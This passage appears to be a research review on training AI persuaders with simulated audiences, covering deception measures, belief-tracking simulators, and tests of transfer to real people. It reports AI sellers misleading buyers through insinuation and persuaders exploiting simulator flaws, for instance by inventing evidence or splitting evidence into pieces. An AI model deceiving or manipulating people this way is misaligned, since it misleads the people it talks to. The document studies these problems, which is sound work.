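If a buyer is wrong about one fact at the start and about three after four messages, the result is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. If the seller corrects the buyer's mistakes, the result is negative. Abdulhai and colleagues then rescale this result to run from 0 to 1.

In one of the paper's sample conversations, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, which it doesn't. The agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel" and "streamlined interface", and the customer ends up believing it has one. The agent scores zero on a count of deceptive statements, but belief misalignment records the false belief. When 20 people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were, their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with the count of deceptive statements (0.67)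 or false statements (0.61).

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to sell houses without misleading the buyer.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning to minimise deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

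The paper's headline figure, a 77.6 per cent reduction, compares the last row with the chat version. The reduction from the starting model is about 74 per cent. The paper reports no significant sacrifice in performance, but the task reward fell by about a quarter. Some of that loss may be appropriate, because an honest seller should lose a viewing when the buyer wants a garden and the house has none.

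Imitation alone nearly halved belief misalignment compared with the chat version, while barely reducing task reward. In the courtroom, the benefit of clean examples faded after subsequent training for belief shift. Here there was no such subsequent training, which may be why the benefit lasted until the final test.

In the house-selling game, instructing models to be honest reduced belief misalignment in only two of eight models and increased it in five. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that some models may overcorrect, for instance by adding so many caveats that they confuse the buyer.

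Measuring beliefs requires the developer to know the truth about everything the conversation covers, which is easy with five facts about a house and much harder with a 15-dollar minimum wage. The measure also depends on how the simulated listener interprets what it hears. An honest seller is penalized if the listener reads too much into a stray remark, while a seller who hints can continue without penalty if the listener misses hints that a person would have taken.

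## Can simulated persuadees be made to change their minds as people do?

Honesty instructions and penalties change the persuader but leave its simulated audience just as gullible. After training with a penalty, a persuader could still win over Wei and colleagues' simulated juror by repeating its evidence. Researchers have therefore also tried to improve the persuadee. Some keep its beliefs in a separate program, some give it a formula for weighing evidence, some add rules from psychology to its instructions, and some train it on messages real people have sent to chatbots.

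### Keeping the beliefs outside the language model

A plain simulated persuadee doesn't store an opinion. When asked how far it agrees with a claim, the model rereads the conversation and produces a plausible number, which need not follow from the arguments. PersuasionTrace, the framework introduced in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, stores the opinion in a *Bayesian network*, a set of statements, each with a probability of being true, joined by arrows that run from reasons to the statements they support or undermine. Each statement has a table that gives its probability for every combination of true and false among the statements that point to it. When one probability changes, the tables determine how much the others change.

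Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a persuadee thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that short videos reduce people's attention span. It would give the claim "Social media are making people stupid" a probability of 70 per cent if it were sure that they do, and 30 per cent if it were sure that they don't. Its belief in the claim is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 50 per cent. A good argument about attention span raises the first belief to 58 per cent, which raises belief in the claim to 0.58 × 0.7 + 0.42 × 0.3, or about 53 per cent. Because an eight-point rise in the first belief adds only about three points to belief in the claim, the persuader has to work on other reasons to get much further.

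In each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into separate arguments. For each argument, it records which belief the argument concerns, how relevant it is, whether it supports or opposes the belief, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility. A fixed formula, rather than the language model, then adjusts the odds of that belief, meaning the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A fairly strong argument might multiply the odds by 1.4, raising the probability from 50 to 58 per cent. Finally, the language model writes the persuadee's reply to fit the new beliefs.

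The researchers compared the network with a plain persuadee and with one that had a description of the network in its prompt but still produced its own ratings. In the table, the likeness scores run from 0 to 100 and all other figures are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Network | Plain model | Model with the network described in its prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to a human, as scored by GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
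| Extra movement after a bare assertion | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | not tested |
| Gap between arguing for and against a claim | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | not tested |
| Error in reproducing a real person's beliefs | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |

The second row comes from a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or that it was false. The figure is how far this moved the persuadee minus how far GPT-5's real arguments moved it. Repeated assertion moved plain persuadees further than the arguments did, but it moved the network less. In a debate about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5's arguments left a plain persuadee's belief at 0.03, while repeated assertion took it to 0.92. The measure counts movement in either direction, so some of the excess may come from persuadees that moved away from the persuader's position, which would be no more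 sensible a response to bare assertion.

The third row shows whether a persuadee is equally hard to move in both directions. The model with the network in its prompt went from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote, but stayed at 0.99 when GPT-5 argued the opposite. A persuader training on it would get large rewards or none depending on which side it had to defend. The same model also did worst in the test with bare assertions, so including the network in the prompt is apparently not enough. The improvement seems to come from having a program do the calculation.

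### How close is the network to real people?

The human data come from 255 conversations, in almost all of which GPT-5 argued against the participant's own view. In most, participants rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each message and at the end. But there is less human evidence for the network than its likeness scores suggest. GPT-5.4 gave those scores after reading 50 human and 50 simulated conversations, along with the ratings. The scores show that a language model finds the network's behaviour plausible, not that the behaviour matches what people do. The network scored slightly higher than the people, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The 50 human conversations came from a group of only 32 participants, so some participants apparently appear more than once.

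The last row of the table is the most direct comparison with people. PersuasionTrace asked 84 participants about the claim on social media and the beliefs behind it. It gave each simulation a participant's starting beliefs, then compared the simulation's final beliefs with those of a real person with similar starting beliefs. The errors of the three simulations differ by less than 0.003, which PersuasionTrace calls a pilot signal. All three came slightly closer to the real person's final beliefs than another person with similar starting beliefs did. This doesn't show that the simulations are more humanlike than people, because people with the same starting beliefs end up with different final beliefs, and a simulation that stays near the average will often have a smaller error than any one person.

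The network's contents come from language models rather than people. One model proposed four beliefs for each claim and the arrows between them, and another supplied the probabilities. The researchers built 27 networks and say that making one for every claim may be impractical.

Two patterns in the human data also fit the network poorly. First, about half of the 84 participants barely changed their opinions, while the other half changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted. In the network, an argument for the claim can only strengthen the belief it addresses, so an opinion won't revert unless the program classifies some of the persuader's arguments as counterproductive. Second, among the 32 participants in the standard condition, GPT-5 was less persuasive when it put more emphasis on its own credentials or trustworthiness, and 750 debates from an earlier experiment showed the same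 tendency. Each simulated persuadee has one of three personalities, responding to logic, emotion or authority, so appeals to credibility persuade some of them without putting any off. Training on these persuadees could still encourage a persuader to pose as an expert.

The choice of simulation nevertheless matters a great deal for judging persuaders. The bare assertion competed with five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 405 conversations per pairing. It came first or second against plain persuadees but last against the network. Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive against the network than against the other persuadees. Nobody collected human reactions to the six persuaders, but a ranking that puts a bare assertion above most of the leading models is hard to believe.

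### Formulas for weighing evidence

Cheng and colleagues give the persuadee a formula from research on human judgement. The starting point is Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is a simple multiplication:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty, which is odds of 0.25. A witness then gives testimony that is four times more likely if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. The juror's new odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is a 50 per cent chance of guilt.

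*Grether's rule*, named after the economist David Grether, allows people to give too much or too little weight to either part:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

If both weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule. If the evidence has a weight of one half, its strength falls from 4 to the square root of 4, which is 2. The new odds are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the belief is 33 per cent. The same testimony has very different effects on different jurors:

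| Weight of the old belief (α) | Weight of the evidence (β) | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | ½ | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% |
| ½ | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 20% |

The juror in the last row doesn't move, because the extra weight on the old belief cancels out the testimony. When that weight is low, even a message containing no evidence changes the juror's belief. With α at one half, such a message moves it from 20 to 33 per cent. A developer who applied this rule after every message would reward the persuader just for sending messages. The drift towards neutral answers in plain language models has a similar effect.

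In *motivated updating*, people resist evidence more the further it would move them from their current belief. Cheng and colleagues model the new belief as a compromise between the old belief and the Bayesian answer. In one version, the old belief gets more weight as the gap between the two widens. With both of that version's parameters set to 1, the testimony moves the juror from 20 to 32 per cent. Evidence with a strength of 16 would move a Bayesian from 20 to 80 per cent, but it moves this juror only to 35.

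In this version, oddly, evidence persuades the motivated juror more when it arrives in separate pieces. Two independent pieces of evidence with a strength of 4 each have a combined strength of 16, and a Bayesian reaches 80 per cent whether they arrive together or separately. The motivated juror reaches 35 per cent if they arrive together but 48 per cent if they arrive one after the other. A persuader would therefore learn to present its evidence a little at a time, a tactic that works only on the simulation unless people share this quirk.

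### Do the formulas fit people?

Cheng and colleagues fitted only Grether's rule to human decisions, so their study can't show which formula describes people best. A language model rated the evidence in each of 56,623 cases from 446 sessions of the Old Bailey, and the researchers found the two weights and the conviction threshold that best explained each session's verdicts. They then gave seven language models the fitted weights for ten sessions and counted how often the models reached the historical verdict. For comparison, they gave the same models a persona that described the tendencies in words.

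The formula did better than the persona with five of the seven models, by 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points. With the two Llama models, it did about two points worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result with the formula, 80.2 per cent, but Llama 3.3-70B reached 79.6 per cent with only a persona. The researchers estimated the weights from verdicts in the same sessions, which gives the formula an advantage. The comparison also has no baseline, such as always guessing the more common verdict. Juries as well as judges decided these cases, so one session's weights may blend the habits of many people. Most importantly, a verdict is a single decision at the end of a trial, so it doesn't show what anyone believed before the evidence or how far each witness moved them.

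A model may not follow the formula either. When Cheng and colleagues told models to use Bayes' rule, the models were still more likely to convict if the strongest evidence came first, although the order shouldn't matter. Halving the persuadee's movement should make early convictions rarer. It did with GPT-5, whose conviction rate after the strongest third of the evidence fell from 87 to 26 per cent, but GPT-OSS-120B's rate rose slightly, from 93.5 to 97.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded small models for giving the formula's answer reduced their average error on new settings by about a quarter.

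The formulas made a large difference to persuaders. Training on a mixture of formulas, rather than only on Bayesian persuadees, often helped much more when the test persuadees had weights drawn from the Old Bailey sessions. The table shows the average rise in belief in guilt. Belief started at 0.5, so the largest possible rise was 0.5.

| Persuader | Trained on Bayesian persuadees | Trained on a mixture |
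|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.257 | 0.440 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.204 | 0.344 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.419 | 0.390 |

Varied practice helped two of the three persuaders a great deal and made the third, Mistral, slightly worse. Cheng and colleagues cite a theorem about a broad family of rules for updating beliefs. It shows that no rule makes listeners easier to persuade than another rule does in every situation. A strategy that is ideal for one kind of listener can therefore work poorly on another, which is a theoretical reason not to rely on one formula.

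The persuadees in these tests were still language models instructed to follow a formula, and the results suggest that they didn't follow it. After training on the mixture, Llama raised the belief of supposedly Bayesian persuadees by 0.491, leaving them 99 per cent sure of guilt on average. That is as implausible for a Bayesian as the near-certainty of Wei and colleagues' juror.

Even a persuadee that calculated perfectly could be misled by false evidence. The formula determines how far evidence of a given strength should move a belief, but the language model rates how strong the evidence is. If the model treats an invented confession as genuine, the formula will produce a large change of opinion. The network in PersuasionTrace, where a language model rates the arguments, has the same weakness.

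### Psychological rules in the persuadee's instructions

Neither approach allows for a listener who becomes annoyed or stops trusting the speaker. Liu and colleagues tried to include such reactions in PersuArena, the simulated setting in which they trained PROBE-RPO. Each persuadee has one of four reasons for resisting:

- *Entrenched belief*: it is certain of its view and wants strong evidence.
- *Identity threat*: its position is part of how it sees itself, so it needs a way to change without losing face.
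- *Autonomy resistance*: it dislikes pressure, however good the argument.
- *Ambivalent avoidance*: it has conflicting motives and puts off the decision.

The persuadee's resistance should also change during the conversation. Commands and repeated arguments make the persuadee more irritable. If the persuader uses the same tactic more than twice without progress, the persuadee becomes permanently immune to that tactic. Bad experiences lower its trust more than good ones raise it.

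In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade the head of critical care to adopt a new procedure for detecting sepsis. Her strongest practical argument is that the hospital faces an accreditation review in six weeks. But he helped develop the existing procedure, and any hint of an administrative motive will make him more hostile. She has to find this out from his replies. A strong argument could never backfire like this if his response were modeled by a formula that only weighs evidence.

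The ideas come from established psychology, but Liu and colleagues chose the details, including the limit of two repetitions. The rules exist only as text in the prompt, and no program keeps a score for trust or irritation, so every change depends on how the language model interprets the conversation. That may be why identity threat was harder to overcome with one model than with another.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, at least 15 per cent of each persuader's messages lowered the simulated persuadee's belief, and for the untrained persuader the figure was 36 per cent. This shows that simulated persuadees can be put off, but not that the same messages would put off a person, or that trust falls faster than it rises. Researchers could test whether trust falls faster by comparing the effects of a broken promise and a kept one, first on the simulation and then on people.

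The persuader's prompt also includes a warning that more pressure and reworded arguments lead towards a refusal. This reveals some of the rules the persuadee follows, which is help the persuader wouldn't have with a stranger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that success partly measures how well a persuader follows this advice. They say PersuArena is for training persuaders under controlled conditions and do not claim that it simulates people with human-level fidelity. No human participants have checked the personas.

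Written rules may also produce caricatures. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which hand-written instructions made simulated users exaggerate the behaviour they were meant to show, some models more than others. A persuadee told to dislike pressure, for example, might take offence at an ordinary request.

### Learning from what people write

MIMESIS, developed mainly at Meta, is a simulated user that learns from human examples instead. It is first trained to predict the person's next message, using 21.2 million examples from conversations between people and assistants. A chat model normally learns to write the assistant's messages, which is one reason it is so polite and informative when it plays the user.

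Ordinary conversation logs don't record what people were thinking, so Phan and colleagues continued training MIMESIS on 2,155 conversations in which users had explained why they wrote each message and how they felt about the reply. MIMESIS learns to write a private thought before each message. A language model identified 13 kinds of difficult behaviour in the same conversations, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements halfway through or ignoring a request for clarification. The last stage, reinforcement learning, rewards MIMESIS for showing such behaviour naturally and at a suitable moment.

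The larger version of MIMESIS scored 94.0 out of 100 on a test of how closely simulated users follow the course of real conversations. Claude Opus 5, the best of the other models, scored 80.6. The difference came mostly from how the simulated users revealed information and paced the conversation. Several ordinary models already matched the user's persona almost perfectly, which supports the view that simulated people lack something other than a detailed persona.

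In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) judged simulators by their effect on the models trained with them. They trained assistants with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user, and then tested the assistants with 283 people. Adding personas to role-playing models produced better assistants, but these were still worse than assistants whose simulator had been trained on human messages. Making the simulator larger helped only if it had been trained on human messages.

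This is the best human evidence for any of the repairs, but it concerns assistants. Someone who wants help with an essay has a reason to cooperate, while a persuadee may have a reason to resist. Logs of conversations with assistants rarely contain a determined persuader. They also don't normally record the user's opinion before and after, and accuracy in the experiments by Pohl and colleagues depended heavily on true starting opinions. A simulator trained on these logs could learn how people phrase their doubts without learning what removes those doubts.

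### Why a harder persuadee isn't necessarily more realistic

Plain simulated persuadees often give in too easily, but making them more stubborn may not make them more realistic. Phan and colleagues had the same GPT-5.5 agent deal with customers played by different simulators. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of its tasks with real people and between 82.4 and 84.4 per cent with three leading chat models, so these simulated customers were too easy. With two small Qwen models that had no training as simulators, it completed about 48 per cent, which made them harder than real people and nearly as far from the human result as the chat models. With simulators trained for the purpose, the agent's completion rate was always within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real people.

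A simulated persuadee can also be as hard to persuade as people are on average, but for the wrong reasons. One that refuses a random 70 per cent of proposals matches a population in which 70 per cent refuse, but a better argument is no more likely to persuade it than a worse one. The Llama model that Tan and colleagues trained to resist misleading arguments came close to this, because it rejected valid corrections too.

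Too much resistance can make the persuader behave worse, as the stubborn juror did in the simulated courtroom. If honest arguments never earn a reward, training can only reinforce dishonest ones. A realistic persuadee should be hard to persuade with a bad argument and easier with a good one, but an overall acceptance rate doesn't measure that difference.

### Why a good fit can fail during training

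Researchers usually test a simulator on messages written by people or ordinary chatbots, but a persuader in training soon writes different ones. Training reinforces the messages that earn the most reward, and some of the highest rewards come from messages that move the simulator more than they would move a person, so the persuader learns to write messages that the simulator gets wrong.

Suppose a simulated persuadee reacts exactly as people do to 999 out of 1,000 kinds of message. The remaining kind has no effect on people but raises the persuadee's belief by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all 1,000 kinds are equally common in the test data, the average error is 0.0009, and the persuadee looks almost perfect. A persuader that discovers the exception will use it in every conversation, which raises the average error to 0.9. The persuadee hasn't changed, but the test result no longer indicates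 its accuracy, because every message it receives is now of a kind that was rare in the test data.

More ordinary human data won't necessarily reveal such an exception, because people may never write that kind of message. Few people would tell a juror that the probability of guilt is now 98 per cent, or describe a video recorded before video existed. A simulator trained on human conversations has no examples of how people react to such messages, so its predictions of those reactions are guesses.

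Varying the persuadees reduces the problem, since a trick that fools one formula or model may fail with another. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing simulators did poorly with other simulators, but the assistant whose simulator had learned from human messages did not. Phan and colleagues trained agents with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the user. Those trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine simulated users that neither group had trained with (29.5 on average, compared with 26.1). But all nine were language models, which may share weaknesses.

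A more direct safeguard would be to pause training at intervals, show the persuader's latest messages to people, and correct the persuadee wherever its reactions differ from theirs. Developers would have to repeat this check, because after each correction the persuader would have to look for new weaknesses. Liu and colleagues kept their simulator fixed while the other model trained, as did Phan and colleagues. PersuasionTrace suggests that future work could audit or restrain persuaders during training by using measures of how closely the persuadee matches people, and warning signs such as a strong reaction to unsupported assertions. It also warns that a faithful simulation of human belief would help anyone who wants to train a better manipulator.

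## Do persuaders trained on simulated audiences persuade real people better?

As of early December 2026, several groups had trained persuaders to shift the opinions of simulated persuadees, but none appears to have published a trial testing whether this training also makes them better at persuading people. Han and colleagues asked people only to judge finished transcripts, and Cheng and You measured transfer only from one language model to others. The closest evidence comes from a small experiment with charity appeals, two comparisons of artificial and human persuadees, and assistants trained with simulated users for tasks other than persuasion. A much larger study used people's own reactions to make models more persuasive.

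### What a convincing test would need

Researchers would randomly assign people to talk to either the trained persuader or the same model before training. Both would argue for the same claims under the same instructions, and participants would rate their agreement before and after. A third group would talk to a chatbot about something unrelated, to measure how much ratings change without persuasion. The gain from training is the average change with the trained persuader minus the average change with the original model.

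Comparing a trained persuader with the original model matters because language models are already persuasive without this training. Hackenburg and colleagues found that two open models not trained to persuade moved British participants by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. A trained persuader could move people just as far even if its training had added nothing.

The trial would also have to be large. Suppose that people's final opinions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points once the analysis accounts for their starting opinions. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of *d* points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the trial needs:

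people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / d²

Reliably detecting a gain of 2.3 points would take about 1,200 people in each group. With 45 in each, the trial could reliably detect only a gain of about 12 points or more, which is larger than the entire effect of an ordinary model.

Fact-checking the persuader's claims would show whether it became more persuasive by inventing evidence, as the courtroom persuaders did. Asking people again later would show whether the change lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained one month after conversations with GPT-4o.

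Two earlier experiments tested both the original and the trained model on people, but neither measured opinions. El and Zou's participants somewhat preferred the trained persuaders' sales pitches, while the 2017 bargaining agent scored lower against people after training.

### A charity persuader tested on 15 people

*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, by Joey Hong and three colleagues at Berkeley, comes closest to the missing trial. The team started with the 1,017 charity conversations that Wang and colleagues had recorded. GPT-3.5 read each finished conversation and suggested better things the persuader could have said. Another model continued the conversation from the improved message, writing both sides, and a language model estimated how much the donor would now give. Adding these rewritten conversations made the collection five times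 as large, and the team then trained a small Llama model on it with reinforcement learning.

The persuader therefore learned partly from simulated reactions, although it never interacted with a simulated donor during training. Those reactions came from a model trained on the human conversations, because ordinary chat models simulated donors who were too agreeable. Hong and colleagues also trained a version of this model on the least successful quarter of the conversations to simulate reluctant donors.

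In the test, 15 people could give up to two dollars to the charity and keep the rest. GPT-3.5 also played donors with four personalities (philanthropic, caring, unfriendly and sceptical) in 400 conversations per persuader. The table shows average donations in dollars.

| Persuader | People | Simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the enlarged collection | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Reinforcement learning on conversations GPT-3.5 invented | 0.52 | 0.64 |
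| GPT-3.5, choosing from a list of strategies | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5, searching ahead for a strategy | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Imitation of the best of the enlarged collection | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Imitation of the best human conversations | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The trained persuader came first with both audiences, but its lead over the best prompted version of GPT-3.5 was 45 cents with simulated donors and only 6 cents with people. Human donations varied so much that the 6-cent lead could easily be chance. If each person had three conversations with each persuader, there would be 45 conversations per persuader, and the standard error of the gap would be about 13 cents, assuming every conversation was independent. There may have been fewer conversations, because Hong and colleagues report a total of nine per person, whereas three with each of the six persuaders would make 18.

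The results look more favourable when the trained persuader is compared with the model that imitated human fundraisers. It raised 43 cents more than the imitator from simulated donors and 26 cents more from people, so more than half of the gain carried over. The two comparisons give different answers because simulated donors gave about the same to the imitator as to the best prompted version of GPT-3.5, while people gave 20 cents more to GPT-3.5 than to the imitator. The experiment didn't include the most important comparison, which is with the Llama model before any training.

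Hong and colleagues attribute their persuader's larger advantage in simulation to the mix of donors. The persuader was best at handling sceptics, and half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical, a larger share than among the participants. If they are right, the simulated audience as a whole could have been misleading even if each donor was fairly realistic.

They also trained a counselling version and compared it with four alternatives in another test with 15 users. Users' negative emotion fell by 1.7 points on a five-point scale with this version, and by 1.4 with the next best system. This is mildly encouraging, but the sample is just as small, and people who want comfort do not resist it as they might resist persuasion.

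### Similar averages, different residents

*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared how simulated and human residents respond to an automated operator that contacts them during a wildfire and tries to get them to leave.

The system, Dialogue Policy Selection, chooses one of several persuasion styles before each message, and GPT-4o-mini writes the message using examples of that style. The selector was trained on recorded conversations in which people played the operator and experimenters played the residents by selecting prerecorded lines. A conversation earned a reward of 1 if the resident agreed to leave and 0 otherwise. The selector learned to estimate which style was most likely to succeed given what the resident had just said. It was not trained on residents played by language models, so the experiment shows how well such residents predict people's responses, but not what a persuader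 learns from them.

Zhang and colleagues compared DiPS with two simpler operators that also used GPT-4o-mini. One had only a short instruction, and the other also received examples from successful human operators. Human participants each chose a character, talked to all three operators in random order and reported whether they had been convinced. The table shows the number of conversations in which the resident agreed to leave, for the nine characters with results from both audiences.

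| Operator | Simulated residents | People playing residents |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 22 of 27 | 42 of 54 |
| Instruction and examples | 21 of 27 | 35 of 54 |
| DiPS | 17 of 27 | 44 of 54 |
| All | 60 of 81 | 121 of 162 |

Simulated and human residents each agreed about three quarters of the time, but DiPS ranked last with the simulated residents and first with the humans. A developer who relied on the simulation would have discarded the operator that did best with people. However, DiPS beat the plain instruction by only two conversations out of 54 among people, so the experiment doesn't establish that DiPS is better.

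Results for individual characters differed more. DiPS failed to persuade the simulated Mary, a 77-year-old with arthritis and a dog, in all three attempts, but persuaded seven of the eight people who played her. The operator with examples persuaded the simulated Mary every time but only two of the eight people. If DiPS were equally likely to persuade the simulated and human Marys, a split as extreme as the one it produced would occur about once in 41 tries. That is suggestive, but the experiment allows 27 such comparisons, and Mary's is among the most striking. The order of the two operators also reversed for Bob, who doesn't want to interrupt his work, but each operator had only three conversations with each audience.

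Some of the difference probably comes from the residents' instructions. The simulated residents were told to raise only the concerns in their profile and to agree once the operator had dealt with them. People did not keep to these rules. The character Ross is stranded with elderly passengers, some of whom can't walk far. In one published conversation, a simulated Ross accepts a promise that help will arrive within 20 minutes. In another, the operator that was given only an instruction keeps telling a human Ross to evacuate on his own, and he eventually asks why he is wasting his time on the call. Operators succeeded in 77 to 84 per cent of conversations when people followed the expected script, but in only 47 to 60 per cent when they made new demands or behaved unexpectedly.

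Zhang and colleagues then revised the simulated residents using the human results. Ross, for instance, would now leave only if he had a concrete transport plan. In new simulations, DiPS came first with 92 per cent, against 88 for the plain instruction and 78 for the operator with examples. The three ranked in the same order with real people, but the researchers had also changed DiPS's own instructions. They have not yet tested the revised operators on new participants, which would show whether the revised simulation can predict a result its designers haven't already seen.

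Even the human results come from role play. No participant actually had to leave home, and a person playing Mary may agree sooner than a frightened 77-year-old would.

### An artificial target that was harder to persuade than people

In DiPS, both kinds of resident were about equally easy to persuade overall. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Jared Moore and colleagues built a much stricter artificial target and used it to compare human persuaders with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had no special training for the game.

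The game involves three policy proposals. In one version, each may affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all the effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only some of the effects and initially prefers C. It will choose A if it learns two particular facts but B if it learns everything, so the persuader has to reveal those two facts and withhold others. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and wants. In the "hidden" condition, it has to ask or guess.

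In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal for its assigned values, given the information it had received. It answered questions truthfully but gave no other information, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In the second experiment, people played the target with assigned values. In the third, they used their own values, which a survey had measured beforehand. The table shows the persuaders' success rates in per cent.

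| Target | o3, hidden | Human persuader, hidden | o3, revealed | Human persuader, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6 | 29 | 65 | 22 |
| People with assigned values | 51 | 34 | 66 | 35 |
| People with their own values | 43 | 37 | 94 | 54 |

When the target's views were hidden, success against the program was a poor guide to success with people. Human persuaders beat o3 by 23 percentage points against the program, but o3 did at least as well as they did with human targets, though its small leads there were not statistically significant. When the views were visible, o3 outperformed human persuaders against both the program and human targets.

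Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have chosen after hearing the same facts as the human targets. In the hidden condition with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51 per cent of people, but the program would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2 per cent of those games. For human persuaders, the figures were 34 and 2 per cent.

Judged by their assigned values, people's choices were almost never worse than the program's and were better in 19 per cent of games, so people weren't simply being careless. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while people could accept the persuader's proposal with no apparent loss to themselves. People may also have volunteered information that the program would not have revealed, which would help explain how o3 succeeded while asking only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted. It gave people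 an average of 4.4 facts, more than twice as many as human persuaders did.

A persuader trained against this program would learn to question its target carefully and would receive almost no reward for the style that worked on people. So a persuadee that is immune to empty rhetoric is not necessarily a good one to train against. The program follows a fixed rule, unlike the plain language-model persuadees that *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* found unable to reproduce human changes of belief. Results from the program therefore can't show how well success against those language models would predict success with people.

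The human figures are also less precise than they look. The 94 per cent figure comes from 18 games. The researchers excluded 182 of 413 games from the second experiment and 224 of 422 from the third because the targets' first choices didn't match their values, and they also dropped unfinished games.

### Learning to ask questions

Training with simulated users can produce habits that help real ones. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask questions before it wrote a description for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and turned the rest into a short request. A simulated user had the full description and answered the assistant's questions, but had instructions not to mention anything the assistant hadn't asked about. The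 reward was:

reward = number of missing details in the assistant's final description / number removed

If the researchers removed eight details and the assistant recovered six, its reward was 0.75. With simulated users who answered every question, training raised the average share recovered from 28 to 78 per cent. When the assistant couldn't ask questions, training left the share at about 14 per cent, so it had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better.

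The researchers then compared the trained assistant with its untrained original in a preregistered experiment, the kind of comparison that persuasion research lacks. In total, 76 people completed 456 rounds, half with each assistant, in random order. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15.

Questions from the trained assistant brought the final image closer to the photograph than questions from the original assistant did. On an automatic measure, similarity improved by an average of 0.0160 over the participant's first request with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the original. Participants using the trained assistant also answered fewer questions (2.8 per round instead of 4.9) and finished about a minute and a half sooner, though each question was longer. The trained assistant's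 advantage was clearest when participants answered three to five questions and was not significant when they answered none or one, which fits the explanation that the questions caused the advantage.

This worked even though the simulation didn't copy people closely. The researchers also trained a version with impatient simulated users, who could stop answering at any point. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones, so the researchers used the patient-trained version in the human experiment. Real participants stopped sooner with the trained assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already said enough. The simulated impatience didn't include that reason for stopping.

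### Why cooperation is easier than persuasion

In the image task, the simulated user supplies facts, and a separate model checks the final description against a list that the assistant can't change. Flattering or pressuring the simulated user therefore earns no reward. A persuader's reward, by contrast, usually depends on the persuadee's reaction, even when that reaction is mistaken.

The image task is also cooperative. A person who wants a particular picture benefits from answering a sensible question, so a question that gets useful information from a simulated user will probably get it from a person too. A persuadee, however, may resent the question, hide the real objection or leave. Image users are also easier to simulate. The model only has to report what is in a description, whereas playing a persuadee requires it to reproduce a change of mind, which language models do much less reliably.

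Cooperation doesn't guarantee transfer, though. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, training an assistant with a role-playing chat model raised its average score with that simulated user, as rated by judge models, from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when people worked on a piece of writing and chose between its replies and those of the untrained original, they preferred the trained assistant in 50.6 per cent of choices, no better than chance. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from human messages won 58.1 per cent of choices.

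Held-out simulators made the first assistant look better than it was. Its score still rose by about 12 points when it was tested with two simulators that were trained on human messages and had not been used in its training. These tests correctly ranked it below the second assistant, so they were more useful for comparing the two than for showing whether training had helped people. Part of the rise may reflect what the two judge models tend to score highly, because the same models supplied the scores in training. Persuaders that do well on held-out simulated persuadees could also do worse with real people than their scores suggest, since many of those results also depend on ratings from language models.

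Changing what the simulation measures may help. *RLHS* simulates the likely consequences of an assistant's answer, then asks for feedback in hindsight. Although this training used only simulated feedback, real people achieved their goals more often and were more satisfied than with assistants trained on the usual immediate feedback. A developer could similarly reward a sales persuader when customers are still pleased after the product arrives. This is harder for political opinions because people may never learn whether changing their minds was a good idea.

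### Training on people's reactions

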